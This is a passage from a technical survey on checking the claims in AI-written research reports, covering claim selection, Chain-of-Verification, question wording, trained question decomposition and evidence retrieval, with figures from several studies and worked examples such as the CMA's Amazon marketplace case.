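*DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks only selected claims. Its program splits a report into parts and gives each part to an agent running on GPT-5-mini, with instructions to focus on key statements that outside sources can confirm or refute, especially those with numbers, dates, events, places or people, and to skip the rest. The agent searches the web for evidence on each chosen statement, whether or not the report cites a source for it, and labels the statement right, wrong or unknown.

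The researchers ran this on 900 reports from nine commercial systems, mostly from August and September 2025. The number of statements chosen per report ranged from 25 for DeepSeek to 87 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent judged 4% to 15% of these statements wrong and another 14% to 29% unknown, depending on the system. Four experts labelled 80 of the statements, counting wrong and unknown as one category, and agreed with the agent on 73%. The researchers re-examined 20 disagreements and sided with the agent in 70% of them.

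These tests cover only the statements that the agent selected, so they don't show how many errors it missed. Some kinds of error would be easy to miss this way because they can occur in sentences without a number, date or name. *DeepFact* lists several from a pilot study of real failures: reversed cause and effect, separate findings merged into one misleading claim, conclusions stretched to a new field, and dropped qualifiers. For example, "The drug reduces heart attacks" may be false if the trial included only people with diabetes.

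*DeepFact* takes 40 claims from each report for experts to verify, sampling them by importance as well as risk. Its researchers say a single hard claim can take an expert hours.

### Signs of risk

A checker can use several signs to rank claims, though the evidence for them is uneven.

- The claim has no citation. This makes it unsupported as it stands, but says less about whether it is false. In Perplexity's 2023 biographies, 36.0% of the supported sentences had citations, and so did 37.6% of the unsupported ones. Research agents also lose citations while assembling a report, as Hirsch and colleagues found, so an uncited claim may have had a good source in the agent's notes.
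- It gives a precise figure, date or title. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported facts, and ten of them contradicted a single Wikipedia sentence on a detail of this kind. One promoted a baseball player from Pitcher of the Week to Pitcher of the Year. Such details are also the easiest to question.
- It rests on one secondary source, such as a news story about a study. Any mistake in the story passes straight into the report, and the study itself offers an obvious place to look. Ten articles based on the same press release amount to one source.
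- Other claims rest on it. This may not make the claim more likely to be wrong, but it makes an error more harmful.
- The subject is obscure. The share of ChatGPT's biographical facts that Wikipedia supported fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least known. Perplexity's accuracy also fell sharply, even though it could search.

The claim most likely to be wrong can differ from the claim whose error would do the most harm. Suppose that one claim has a 30% chance of being wrong and nothing depends on it, while another has a 5% chance but ten further claims depend on it. If each claim that fails counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.3 for the first and 0.05 × 11 = 0.55 for the second, so the question should go to the second.

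Back-tracking can help find such claims. DEER records which earlier sentence an uncited claim depends on, so counting the links to each sentence shows roughly how many later claims depend on it.

### Where an agent's errors begin

DeepHalluBench, first released in January 2026, is a benchmark for tracing errors through an agent's work, not only in the finished report. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) divided the work of six agents into rounds of planning, searching and summarising, then split the plans into separate actions and the summaries into separate claims. They checked whether each claim matched the documents the agent had retrieved, and whether each action fit the user's request without relying on something the agent had made up earlier.

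Between 22% and 32% of the claims were either invented or attached to the wrong source. These rates are not typical, because Zhan and colleagues chose the 100 tasks for their tendency to produce such errors. They could also link later errors to earlier ones for three of the agents. In Gemini's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to others arose in the first third of the work, compared with the 33% expected from an even spread. Salesforce's open-source agent, however, made over 40% of its errors in the last third.

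Zhan and colleagues linked two false claims if a model judged that the first implied the second. These links don't prove propagation, because both claims could come from the same misread page. A more direct measure, the share of planned actions based on something the agent had made up earlier, was under 2% for every agent they could measure.

Errors spread even less in text that a model writes from memory. Zhao, Liu and colleagues changed a fact in the first sentence of biographies by GPT-4o, such as a date of birth, and had the model continue. Accuracy fell by only half a percentage point in the second sentence and didn't fall at all over the rest of the text. Most facts in a biography don't depend on one another, but more of the claims in a research report build on earlier ones, as when an estimate of market size feeds into a growth forecast and then a recommendation. One error is a reason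 to question the claims that depend on it, but not necessarily the rest of the page.

The agents also relied heavily on what they found first and used less of what they retrieved as the work went on, even when the later material was more relevant. Among highly relevant groups of passages, they ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones, so a lone source that contradicts the others is more likely to go unused. Early findings are therefore good candidates for a question, especially when newer figures may exist. A finding from the agent's first search may appear anywhere in the report, so a checker without the log has to judge from the text which claims support others.

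### Why selection limits everything after it

A check catches an error only if four things go right. The checker has to choose the claim (probability *s*), write a question that would expose the error (*q*), find the evidence (*e*) and judge the answer correctly (*j*). If each probability applies to the errors that got through the previous steps, the chance of catching an error is

P = *s* × *q* × *e* × *j*.

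With the invented values 0.6, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, P is about 0.39. Out of 100 errors, the checker chooses 60, writes a revealing question for 54, finds evidence on 43 and judges 39 correctly. It misses the other 61, even though each step works more than half the time.

| Step | Value | Errors caught if the value rises by 0.1 | Errors caught if the step is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the claim | 0.6 | 45 | 65 |
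| Writing the question | 0.9 | 43 | 43 |
| Finding the evidence | 0.8 | 44 | 49 |
| Judging the answer | 0.9 | 43 | 43 |

The same small improvement helps most at the weakest step, because the gain is the improvement multiplied by the other three values. Here that step is selection. Making the other three steps perfect would catch only 60 errors, fewer than perfect selection alone. With different values, another step could be the weakest. In *Factcheck-Bench*, for instance, annotators could settle only 439 of the 661 factual claims with the evidence an automatic search had collected, which suggests an *e* of about 0.66 for that search.

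A value of 0.6 for selection is also hard to reach. If extraction first finds 91% of the claims, the checker must choose about two thirds of the errors among them. Suppose a report has 360 claims, 18 of them wrong, and the checker can ask 40 questions. If it chose claims at random, it would include two errors on average. To reach 0.6, it has to include 11, so more than a quarter of its choices must be errors when only 5% of all claims are.

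The table's figures are calculated as if the extra errors selected were as easy to handle as the others, but often they won't be. If the checker also questions broad conclusions, the chance of selecting an error might rise from 0.6 to 0.8. But if the chance of finding evidence on those conclusions is only 0.4, the checker catches about 6 more errors per 100 instead of 13. Questioning more claims also causes more false alarms, which P doesn't measure.

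### When the checker's confidence misleads

Questioning only the claims that the checker flags as doubtful can miss most of the unsupported ones. Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge facts from biographies it had written, without looking anything up. It accepted about 90% of them, but annotators had found only 58% supported. Even if all the facts it rejected were unsupported, it would have caught only about 24% of the unsupported facts (10 out of every 42). Using 0.24 instead of 0.6 in the worked example lowers the number of errors caught from 39 to about 16.

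That model is old, and newer ones may judge their own knowledge better. But a model that learned a false statement and then wrote it will still tend to judge it to be true when rereading it.

A model's confidence carries some information about which claims to question. A checker called FIRE searches only when the model's confidence falls below a threshold, and *MAD-Fact* reports that it has much lower costs with no loss of accuracy. But when most claims are true, a checker can have high accuracy and still miss the false ones. If 5% of claims are false, a checker that accepts every claim is 95% accurate and catches no errors.

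A confidence score can mislead even when the evidence is available. To save money, Zhan and colleagues used a small model to judge whether a passage supports or refutes a claim. On claims based on Wikipedia, its verdicts were right 98% of the time when its confidence was above 0.99, but only 68% of the time when it was between 0.90 and 0.95 (a group of just 25 claims). On scientific claims, its verdicts above 0.99 were right 90% of the time. The researchers therefore send every claim that scores below 0.99 to a larger model. Such a cut-off needs testing on claims from the field where it will be used.

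Low confidence in a claim is a good reason to add it to the list, but high-confidence claims may also need checking, particularly if the checker is the model that wrote the draft.

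## Writing the questions and answering them without the draft in view

After choosing a claim, the checker has to write a question about it and answer it without repeating any mistake in the draft. When one model does both jobs, it may repeat the mistake because models tend to copy text already in their input. Separate answering, which means answering the question without the draft in view, removes the text the model would copy. But hiding the draft helps little if the question itself contains the doubtful detail.

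Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested both hiding the draft and rewording the questions.

### How Chain-of-Verification works

The method has four steps, and the same model carries out all of them:

1. It drafts an answer to the user's query.
2. It reads the query and the draft, and writes questions that test the draft's facts. If the draft dates the Mexican–American War to 1846–1848, one question might be "When did the Mexican American war start and end?"
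3. It answers the questions.
4. It reads the draft again, together with the questions and answers, and writes a corrected version.

Dhuliawala and colleagues compared four versions of the third step. They differ in what the model can see while it answers. (Every prompt also contains a few worked examples.)

| Version | What the model sees when it answers a question |
|---|---|
| Joint | The query, the draft, and the earlier questions and answers |
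| Two-step | The list of questions and its earlier answers, but not the draft |
| Factored | That question alone |
| Factor and revise | That question alone, with a separate comparison afterwards |

In the joint version, the model writes and answers the questions in a single prompt, with the draft still in view. The two-step version hides the draft when the model answers, but one wrong answer can still influence the next. The factored version prevents that too, but it needs a separate prompt for each question.

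Factor and revise adds another prompt for each question, containing the original fact, the question and the new answer. The model labels the fact consistent, partly consistent or inconsistent with the answer, and then uses the labels in the final rewrite. The published prompts for biographies introduce the new answers with the words "From another source", although the answers come from the same model. This wording may make the model more likely to overrule its draft.

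In every version, the model, Llama 65B from early 2023, answered all the questions from memory. The experiments therefore show how well a model can catch mistakes using only what it already knows, which is harder than checking with web search.

### What separate answering gained

The first test had 56 questions, such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" Dhuliawala and colleagues compared the answers with Wikidata, a public database, and measured precision, the share of listed people who belong on the list.

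| Version | Precision | Right names per list | Wrong names per list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 0.17 | 0.59 | 2.95 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.79 |

Checking with the draft in view helped a lot, and hiding the draft helped further. The two-step version removed 77% of the wrong names, but also 36% of the right ones. Dhuliawala and colleagues call that loss relatively small, but it would be serious in a research report, where it would mean deleting more than a third of the sound claims that the checker questioned.

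About 17% of the names in the drafts were right, but Llama answered about 70% of the questions correctly when asked about the same people one at a time. Similarly, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but correctly answered Chicago when asked directly where she was born.

This is some of the best evidence for asking narrow questions, though the two percentages measure different tasks. Even with the same knowledge, recalling where a named person was born is easier than recalling people born in a named city. A model that is right 70% of the time is also not very reliable. If it gets 30% of birthplaces wrong, it will reject roughly 30% of the right names, which is close to the 36% it actually lost.

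The second test used biographies, which are closer to a report. Dhuliawala and colleagues scored them with an automatic version of FActScore. Multiplying the score by the average number of facts gives a rough count of the right ones, and the remainder are wrong.

| Version | Score | Facts per biography | Right (approx.) | Wrong (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
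| Joint | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor and revise | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

With factor and revise, the number of correct facts fell slightly, from about 9.3 to 8.8, while the number of wrong ones halved, from about 7.3 to 3.5. Most of the improvement in the score therefore came from removing errors.

Hiding the draft raised the score by 2.9 points (from joint to factored), and adding the explicit comparison raised it by another 7.7. The comparison also seems to have preserved some correct facts that the simpler versions lost. A checker that answers its questions separately but then puts everything into a single rewriting prompt may miss the larger of the two gains.

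Dhuliawala and colleagues also report that their method beat Perplexity's search-based system, which scored 61.6% on the automatic measure. That result is doubtful, because human annotators in the original FActScore study gave Perplexity 71.5%. Even on the automatic measure, Perplexity did better on very rare facts, which a model can't recover by asking itself better questions if it never learned them.

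### Open questions and yes/no questions

Dhuliawala and colleagues tried wording the follow-up questions as open questions, as yes/no questions and with a fixed template, "Does X answer the question". They tested each wording on a harder set of 55 list questions, such as "Name some Endemic orchids of Vietnam". The figures are again the precision of the final lists.

| Type of question | Draft in view (joint) | Draft hidden (factored) |
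|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Yes/no, written by the model | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Open, written by the model | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Open questions did best, but only when the draft was hidden. When the draft was in view, they did no better than yes/no questions, presumably because the model could read the answer from the draft either way. The template did worst. It is also a yes/no question, and it makes the model judge the whole original query again instead of one fact.

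The differences are small. Going by the average list length, the factored version's final lists contained about 110 names in total, so the gap between 0.22 and 0.19 is about three or four names.

Some examples from ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, suggest that the gap arises because the model tends to agree with claims contained in a question. It correctly gave 29 July 1957 when asked for the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida's date of birth, but said yes when asked whether he was born on 27 July 1957. It also agreed that John F. Kennedy Jr. was born in Boston, then added that he was born at a hospital in Washington, D.C.

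DeepVerifier uses yes/no questions, but unlike this experiment, it ran on a newer model and its checker can search the web. Either difference could make the wording of the questions less important. A checker that finds a page plainly stating the date is unlikely to agree with a wrong one. The newer models in the *FineVerify* tests were nearly always right when judging stated conditions, a task much like answering yes/no questions. But neither study compared yes/no questions with open ones, so DeepVerifier might have caught more errors with open questions.

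A question's wording can still matter when the checker searches for an answer. A query that contains the wrong date may favour pages that repeat it. (RARR compared questions with whole sentences as search queries.) If a page is ambiguous, the model may also read it as supporting what the question assumes.

Open questions are the safer default. They take no more effort to ask, and if the draft is wrong, their answers give the correct value, which a bare "no" does not. Yes/no questions suit claims with no detail to leave blank, such as a claim about whether a company has any debt.

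An open question still has to ask about the same event as the claim it checks. To illustrate how their method detects an inconsistency, Dhuliawala and colleagues use a draft that mentions the US annexation of Texas in 1845. The question "When did Texas secede from Mexico?" gets the answer 1836, and they write that the comparison step should flag this as inconsistent. This would be a false alarm, because Texas broke away from Mexico in 1836 and joined the United States in 1845, so both dates are correct.

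### Three questions about one claim

The research report with the wrong closing date for the Amazon case contains a real claim to practise on. Haque and colleagues reproduce the sentence, which says that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) accepted commitments from Amazon about its marketplace in February 2024 and closed its investigation. It cites the CMA's page *Investigation into Amazon's Marketplace*, where the case timetable gives 3 November for "CMA commitments decision published and investigation closed".

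That entry has no year, but the entries below it indicate 2023, and the CMA's *Decision to accept binding commitments under the Competition Act 1998 from Amazon* (2023) gives the full date, 3 November 2023.

A leading question would be "Did the CMA close its Amazon investigation in February 2024?" A model answering from memory might agree, as GPT-3.5 did about Kishida's birthday. A checker that opens the timetable should answer "no", but would then need a second question to find the right date.

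A vague question would be "What happened in the CMA's Amazon case?" The CMA has had several cases involving Amazon, so a search could return any of these:

- The CMA's *Amazon / Deliveroo merger inquiry*, in which the authority announced a decision on 11 December 2019.
- A consumer case connected with online reviews, in which Amazon had given formal undertakings by the time of a CMA (2025) press release on 6 June 2025.
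- A CMA announcement about commitments from both Amazon and Meta.
- The right case but the wrong event, such as the end of the public consultation on 1 September 2023.

These results could mislead a checker in two ways. It might compare February 2024 with the date of another event and report a contradiction for the wrong reason. It might also read that the CMA accepted Amazon's commitments and mark the whole sentence, including the date, as supported.

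A good question would be "If the CMA has closed the investigation into Amazon's Marketplace that it opened in July 2022, on what day, month and year did it do so?" The answer should be 3 November 2023. The opening date distinguishes the case from the others, and asking for the year makes the checker look beyond the incomplete timetable entry. The question starts with "if" because "When did the CMA close the investigation?" assumes it has closed, which could lead a model to supply a date for a case that is still open.

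The same approach works for other claims:

1. Pick one detail that could be wrong, such as a date, an amount, a name or a cause.
2. Leave that detail out of the question, but include enough of the others to identify the event.
3. Write down which answers would refute the claim. Here, any date outside February 2024 would.
4. Send the question to a fresh prompt that contains neither the draft nor the expected answer.
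5. Compare the answer with the draft in another prompt, as in factor and revise.

A question does not test the details it assumes. The good question assumes that the CMA ran the investigation and that it concerned Amazon's marketplace. If those details are also in doubt, each needs its own question.

### Questions about what a claim implies

A claim can mislead even if every stated detail is right. If the report had given the correct date, a reader might still conclude that the CMA had found Amazon guilty or cleared it. The CMA did neither. In a press release during the consultation, it explained that accepting commitments would not involve stating whether Amazon had broken competition law (CMA, 2023). A checker could ask "What did the CMA decide about whether Amazon had broken competition law?" The answer would not contradict the original sentence, but it would refute a later one that describes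 Amazon as cleared.

For *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (2022), Chen, Sriram and colleagues hired eight people with experience in literature or politics to write yes/no questions about political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The annotators read each claim alongside the fact-checkers' explanation of their rating, and wrote the questions that the explanation answered. The resulting dataset, ClaimDecomp, has 6,555 questions about 1,200 claims.

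One Facebook post claimed that Nancy Pelosi had bought $1.25 million of Tesla stock the day before President Biden ordered all federal vehicles to be electric. A literal question comes directly from the post's wording, such as whether the order covered all federal vehicles. An implied question is about something the post only suggests, such as "Were the stock purchases improper insider trading?" The fact-checkers answered that they were not.

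In a sample of 100 claims, about a third of the questions were implied. Of these, 39% depended on knowledge of the subject, 38% on the context of the claim, and 17% on an unstated meaning like the one in the Tesla post. Others concerned the proper use of statistics. In one example, Biden quoted correct figures, but they came from different periods, so comparing them was misleading. Research reports that take numbers from several sources can easily contain the same mistake.

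Chen, Sriram and colleagues then trained T5-3B, a small model from before ChatGPT, to write the questions. They measured how many of the annotators' questions it recovered for 50 claims.

| What the model could read | Literal questions recovered | Implied questions recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The claim and basic details such as speaker and date | 74% | 18% |
| The same, plus the fact-checkers' explanation | 95% | 50% |

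The overall scores suggest that about 42 of the test's 146 questions were implied, so the model found around eight of these from the claim alone and 21 with the explanation. Newer models would probably do better, but part of the problem is missing information, since nobody can tell from a sentence alone that its two figures cover different periods.

A checker can deal with this in two rounds, first writing the literal questions and then, after reading the evidence, asking what else a reader would need to know. It should also rewrite questions like those in ClaimDecomp before answering them separately, because Chen, Sriram and colleagues let their questions rely on the claim for context. For example, "Were the stock purchases improper insider trading?" doesn't identify the buyer, the company or the date, so a checker could not answer it without seeing the claim.

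### Training a model to ask useful questions

Most of these methods rely on a prompt to produce good questions, and the model never learns which of its questions helped. *DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, May 2026) instead uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Its model is a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from 2024.

The model receives a claim and an evidence document. It breaks the claim into parts, asks and answers at least two questions, and then labels the claim supported or refuted. During training it wrote eight such attempts for each of 5,464 claims, and seven rewards added up to a score for each attempt. Two of these rewards are for following the required format and reaching the right verdict. The others concern the questions and answers:

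- The number of questions should be close to the number that GPT-5-mini needed for the same claim.
- The questions should differ from one another.
- The answers should be sufficient. A judge model that sees the claim and the answers, but not the document, should reach the right verdict.
- Each question should be answerable from the document and ask about one thing, and its answer should agree with the document. The judge scores these three qualities separately, and the program multiplies them, so a question that the document can't answer scores zero however well it is worded.
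- Each question should be necessary.

To measure necessity, the judge decides on the claim using all the answers, then again with one answer removed.

| Verdict with all answers | Verdict without this answer | Score for the question |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 1 (necessary) |
| Right | Right | 0.5 (redundant) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 (neutral) |
| Wrong | Right | −1 (harmful) |

The attempt gets the score of its worst question, so several good questions can't make up for a harmful one. Roy Dipta and colleagues had first asked the judge to rate each question's relevance, but it scored nearly all of them around 0.9, even those only loosely related to the claim.

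For the false claim that the author of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Animal Farm* won the Nobel Prize in Literature, the trained model generates questions about who wrote each book, then about whether the author won the prize. The question about the prize is necessary because the judge could not refute the claim without its answer. The question about *Animal Farm* is probably redundant, because the fact that George Orwell did not win the prize is enough to refute the claim.

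Roy Dipta and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on true claims and accuracy on false claims. All methods in this table use models of the same size.

| Method | Average of nine test sets | CoverBench | LLM-AggreFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 83.7 | 52.5 | 74.9 |
| Reasoning, then verdict | 83.3 | 59.7 | 77.2 |
| Best earlier question-based method in each column | 81.9 | 58.3 | 77.1 |
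| DecomposeRL | 86.3 | 62.5 | 77.0 |

On the nine test sets, all eight earlier question-based methods did worse than simply asking for a verdict, while DecomposeRL did 2.6 points better. These nine sets share sources with the training data, so two other benchmarks, LLM-AggreFact and CoverBench, were meant to test the method on unfamiliar material. But an appendix table lists 1,069 training claims from LLM-AggreFact, which leaves CoverBench as the only clearly unfamiliar test. DecomposeRL beat ordinary reasoning by 2.8 points on CoverBench.

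The necessity reward seemed to matter most for unfamiliar claims. Without it, accuracy on CoverBench fell from 62.5 to 53.9, while the average on the nine familiar sets hardly changed. This drop is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because CoverBench accuracy also moved between 54.3 and 62.5, without a steady trend, when the researchers varied the share of training claims with known verdicts. They did not repeat those runs to see how much of the movement was chance.

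Still, a checker can use the idea behind the reward without any training. Before searching, it can drop any question for which no plausible answer would change the verdict.

DecomposeRL keeps the claim in view while it answers its questions. In one of its published failures, the claim was that three of the five top-earning golfers on the 2001 PGA Tour were American, and the evidence table listed four Americans. The model generated a good open question, "How many of the golfers are from the United States?", but answered three, leaving out Davis Love III. It then labelled the claim supported with 99.8% confidence. It may just have miscounted, but its answer matched the number in the claim, which it would not have seen if the claim had been hidden.

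### Keeping the checker out of the writer's context

A research agent's context contains its draft, its plan, its searches and its reasons for trusting one source over another. A checker that reads all this may adopt the agent's assumptions. The technical report *Apodex 1.1* (Apodex Team, August 2026) describes a research system that gives its checkers separate contexts for this reason.

A main agent divides the task among other agents. A checker then receives one claim, the evidence for it and any relevant requirement for the final report. It tries to refute the claim, for example by looking for counterexamples, consulting a different type of source, or checking names, dates, numbers and formulas. It reports which claim failed, the evidence against it and what needs repair, and the main agent can reopen that part of the work.

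The previous version of Apodex already had separate contexts. The new version also narrows the checkers' tasks, because a checker that tries to solve the whole problem again can introduce its own errors. Wan and colleagues found something similar when they removed decomposition from DeepVerifier.

This separation is only partial, because the checker sees the claim and the evidence chosen to support it, though not how the main agent reached its conclusion. The checker needs the claim to look for counterexamples and the evidence to judge whether a citation is sound. But seeing the claim may influence its answer, and an instruction to attack the claim could cause false alarms if the checker treats it as a requirement to find a fault. For a date or a figure, the checker could first answer an open question without seeing the claim, then compare its answer with the claim.

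The published scores don't show how much the checkers contribute. On FrontierFinance, a benchmark of financial work, Apodex 1.1 scored 48.7 as a single agent and 54.3 as a team. Besides the checkers, the team had more agents working in parallel and used more computation, so any of these could explain the gain.

### Errors that separate answering cannot remove

Hiding the draft prevents copying, but a model may make the same mistake again without seeing it. Let *c* be the probability that a checker copies a wrong detail from the draft, and *b* the probability that it would give the same wrong answer anyway. The probability that it repeats the error is

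*r* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *b*.

With the invented values *c* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.4, *r* is 0.58. Separate answering reduces *c* to zero, but *r* is still 0.4. In the Wikidata test, 33% of the wrong names remained after the joint version and 23% after the two-step version. Some of those remaining errors probably came from false beliefs that the model held in both steps, though the final rewrite may also have kept names that the answers contradicted.

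A model that has learned the myth that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon will probably confirm it, however neutrally the question is worded. Using another model as the checker helps only if that model hasn't learned the same myth, and models often learn from much of the same text. Retrieval helps more, provided the checker doesn't use the same unreliable page as the writer. Similarly, the Apodex Team do not accept a training task just because its tests and reference solution agree, since both could contain the same error.

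Answering the questions without the draft in view also doesn't fix badly chosen questions. The model that writes the questions has to read the draft, so it tends to ask about what is there. If a report on a drug leaves out the largest trial, the answers to questions about the trials it does mention may all support the report. A question can also contain the writer's false assumption, as in "Why did sales fall in 2024?" when sales rose.

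Finally, a conclusion can be wrong even when all the answers are right. Each of Biden's figures would have passed a separate check, because the error was in comparing them. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that they addressed only directly stated factual errors, and that errors can also occur in reasoning or as part of opinions. To catch a faulty inference, a checker has to look at the relevant claims together, alongside the draft's argument. It can still check the individual facts first without seeing the argument, so that the argument doesn't influence its answers.

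## Finding evidence that answers the questions

A checker needs outside sources to correct a false belief that it shares with the writer. It turns its question into a search query, chooses pages from the results, and extracts the passage that answers the question. A mistake at any of these steps can lead the checker to report that it found no support for a claim, even though good evidence exists.

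### From question to passage

| Step | What can go wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Search query | It uses different words from the source, or fits several people, companies or events | The results are on the right topic but don't answer the question, or they give conflicting answers |
| Choice of pages | The checker picks a second-hand account, or relies on the snippet in the search results | The passage names another source for the fact |
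| Reading | A paywall, a block on automated visitors or a length limit cuts off the text | The text is very short, stops mid-sentence or is just a login notice |
| Extraction | The passage lacks a date, unit or condition, or the answer is spread over several pages | The passage answers only part of the question |

Searches often fail because the claim and the source use different words. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports that on SciFact, a set of scientific claims with matching paper abstracts, retrieval failed mainly when a claim used a synonym that was not in the abstract. For example, a search for "heart attack" might miss a paper that only uses "myocardial infarction".

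Combining two kinds of search reduces this problem. Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the query. Dense retrieval converts the query and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then ranks the passages by how close their numbers are to the query's. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, merge the two rankings by adding up a score for each passage:

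score = Σ 1/(60 + *r*),

where *r* is the passage's position in each list, counting from zero. A passage that comes first in one list and third in the other scores 1/60 + 1/62, or about 0.033. One that comes first in one list and is missing from the other scores about 0.017. It ranks lower but stays in the results, so a synonym doesn't have to exclude it.

A query can also return evidence about the wrong entity. One claim in *Factcheck-Bench* is "Lawson was first established in 1975". The Japanese company Lawson dates from 1975, but *DeepFact* points out that the brand goes back to an American dairy store of 1939. A checker that finds both dates may think they contradict each other, although they refer to two different businesses.

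Some questions need several searches in a row. Pavlíček and colleagues use the made-up claim "The founder of Acme was born in France". The evidence is in three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The last passage mentions neither Acme nor Mira, so a search based on the claim could easily miss it. The checker first has to find out who founded Acme, then use the answer in its next query.

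Reading a page can fail too. In tests by Onweller and colleagues, links failed because the page no longer existed, a paywall or bot detection blocked access, or the connection timed out. They also checked whether a page was on topic using only its first 5,000 characters, less than two pages of print, so a relevant table further down a long government report would not have counted.

### Evidence that the checker finds but doesn't use

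A verdict of "not enough information" can follow a successful search. Pavlíček and colleagues tested this on an open model with 9 billion parameters, using 293 short claims from three fact-checking datasets. They compared the passages the model read, up to eight per claim, with the evidence human annotators had used.

In the first test, the model searched small collections that contained only the annotators' evidence. A single search retrieved complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. Even so, the system gave "not enough information" for 34 claims the annotators had marked as true or false. In 33 of these cases, the model had read the complete evidence. It declined to decide in 15 of them. In the other 18 it reached a firm verdict, but automatic validation rules overturned it.

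The second test used full collections, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages. Accuracy with a single search fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, so finding evidence is a serious problem in realistic collections.

More elaborate searching did not solve the problem. One method wrote up to three questions about the claim, searched for each, and then ran a follow-up search for each unanswered question. Another used an agent that chose its own searches. In the first test, these methods used two to nine times as many model calls as a single search and gave no consistent improvement. In the second, none recovered the lost accuracy. In a further run, a simpler method that checked whether the evidence was sufficient before searching again gained one to four points.

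These results come from a small model and mostly simple claims, so a stronger model might write better follow-up queries. But they are still a reason to save the passages behind each verdict, because without those passages nobody can tell whether a checker needs better searches or better judgement.

### How DeepFact-Eval searches

DeepFact-Eval, the checker in *DeepFact*, was built for research reports, where the evidence is often deep inside a scientific paper. It checks a sentence in five steps:

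1. It reads the whole report to establish what the sentence means in context.
2. It writes up to five broad search queries to cover the relevant literature.
3. It retrieves documents through Google Search, and a cheaper model summarises each one.
4. It writes follow-up questions for each document, to extract details that matter to the claim but are missing from the summary.
5. It decides whether the evidence is sufficient. If not, it can run one more round from step 2. Otherwise it gives a verdict and explains it using the documents.

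Summaries often drop qualifiers, which the fourth step is meant to recover. If the summary of a drug trial omits that every patient had diabetes, asking "Which patients did the trial include?" would recover that detail.

DeepFact-Eval checks each sentence as a whole, though its explanations sometimes go through the parts one by one. Because it starts from the report, it also doesn't answer questions separately.

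The researchers tested DeepFact-Eval on 621 sentences from 15 reports, including 120 that they had falsified. They counted both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported. DeepFact-Eval's accuracy was 14 points higher than that of the best earlier system, GPT-Researcher, an open-source research agent that they adapted as a checker. When they resampled the reports to allow for chance, the 95% interval for this lead was 7 to 23 points.

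The checkers make very different kinds of mistakes, which accuracy alone does not show. The paper gives precision and recall for supported claims, from which readers can estimate the share of unsupported claims that the checkers caught.

| Checker | Accuracy | Unsupported claims caught (approx.) | Supported claims wrongly flagged | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-5 | 87.2% | 80% | 8% | Not given |
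| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 75% | 12% | $1.16 |
| The same, in groups of 5 | 77.9% | 61% | 12% | $0.30 |
| The same, in groups of 10 | 76.3% | 56% | 11% | $0.21 |
| GPT-Researcher, GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | 22% | 1% | $0.18 |
| SAFE, GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | 80% | 59% | Negligible |

SAFE caught about as many unsupported claims as the best version of DeepFact-Eval, but it also flagged more than half of the sound ones. Snippet-based checkers like SAFE often treat a claim as unsupported when retrieval fails. GPT-Researcher instead accepted nearly every claim, because it tended to treat a document on the same topic as support.

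The grouped versions check related claims together so that the claims can share documents. This lowers accuracy, almost entirely because more errors are missed, while false alarms hardly change. In groups of ten, the share of unsupported claims caught falls from about 75% to 56%. The researchers describe the loss of accuracy as minor, but it is considerable for someone looking for errors.

At these December 2025 prices, checking all 142 statements in an average GPT-5 report from the *DeepTRACE* audit would cost about $165 with the full method, or about $30 if they were checked in groups of ten. Checking 40 selected claims with the full method would cost about $46.

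It isn't clear how much the follow-up questions contribute, because none of the paper's "model ablations" removes them or the second round of searching. The ablations only replace GPT-4.1 with other models, of which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 81.5% and the open model Qwen-3-32B scored 72.5%. There is some evidence that the gain isn't just due to more searching, because a larger search budget raised GPT-Researcher's cost to $0.28 per claim and lowered its accuracy to 68.3%. The version in groups of ten was more accurate and cost less.

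The test may also favour DeepFact-Eval, because the experts who set the correct labels had revised some of them after reading its verdicts and explanations. On existing datasets, whose labels it had not influenced, it agreed with the labels on 84.6% of claims from SciFact, 82% from Factcheck-Bench and 55% from ExpertQA. The ExpertQA figure probably understates its accuracy, because when experts reviewed 30 of the disagreements without seeing either verdict, they sided with DeepFact-Eval in 28.

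Two of the published failures show what this kind of search can miss. In one, a report stated that some research proposes training "reward models" to evaluate long texts. DeepFact-Eval accepted the claim because it found a paper that describes an earlier study this way. But the earlier study used existing models as judges and did not train a reward model. Checking the original study with a follow-up question would have revealed this.

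The other sentence described several question sets as "multi-hop", meaning that each question requires combining several facts. DeepFact-Eval confirmed that a research agent's developers had used those sets, but missed that one of them, Natural Questions, is generally considered single-hop.

### The cited page or the wider web

Opening the page that the report cites is the cheapest way to look for evidence. It finds different errors from a wider search.

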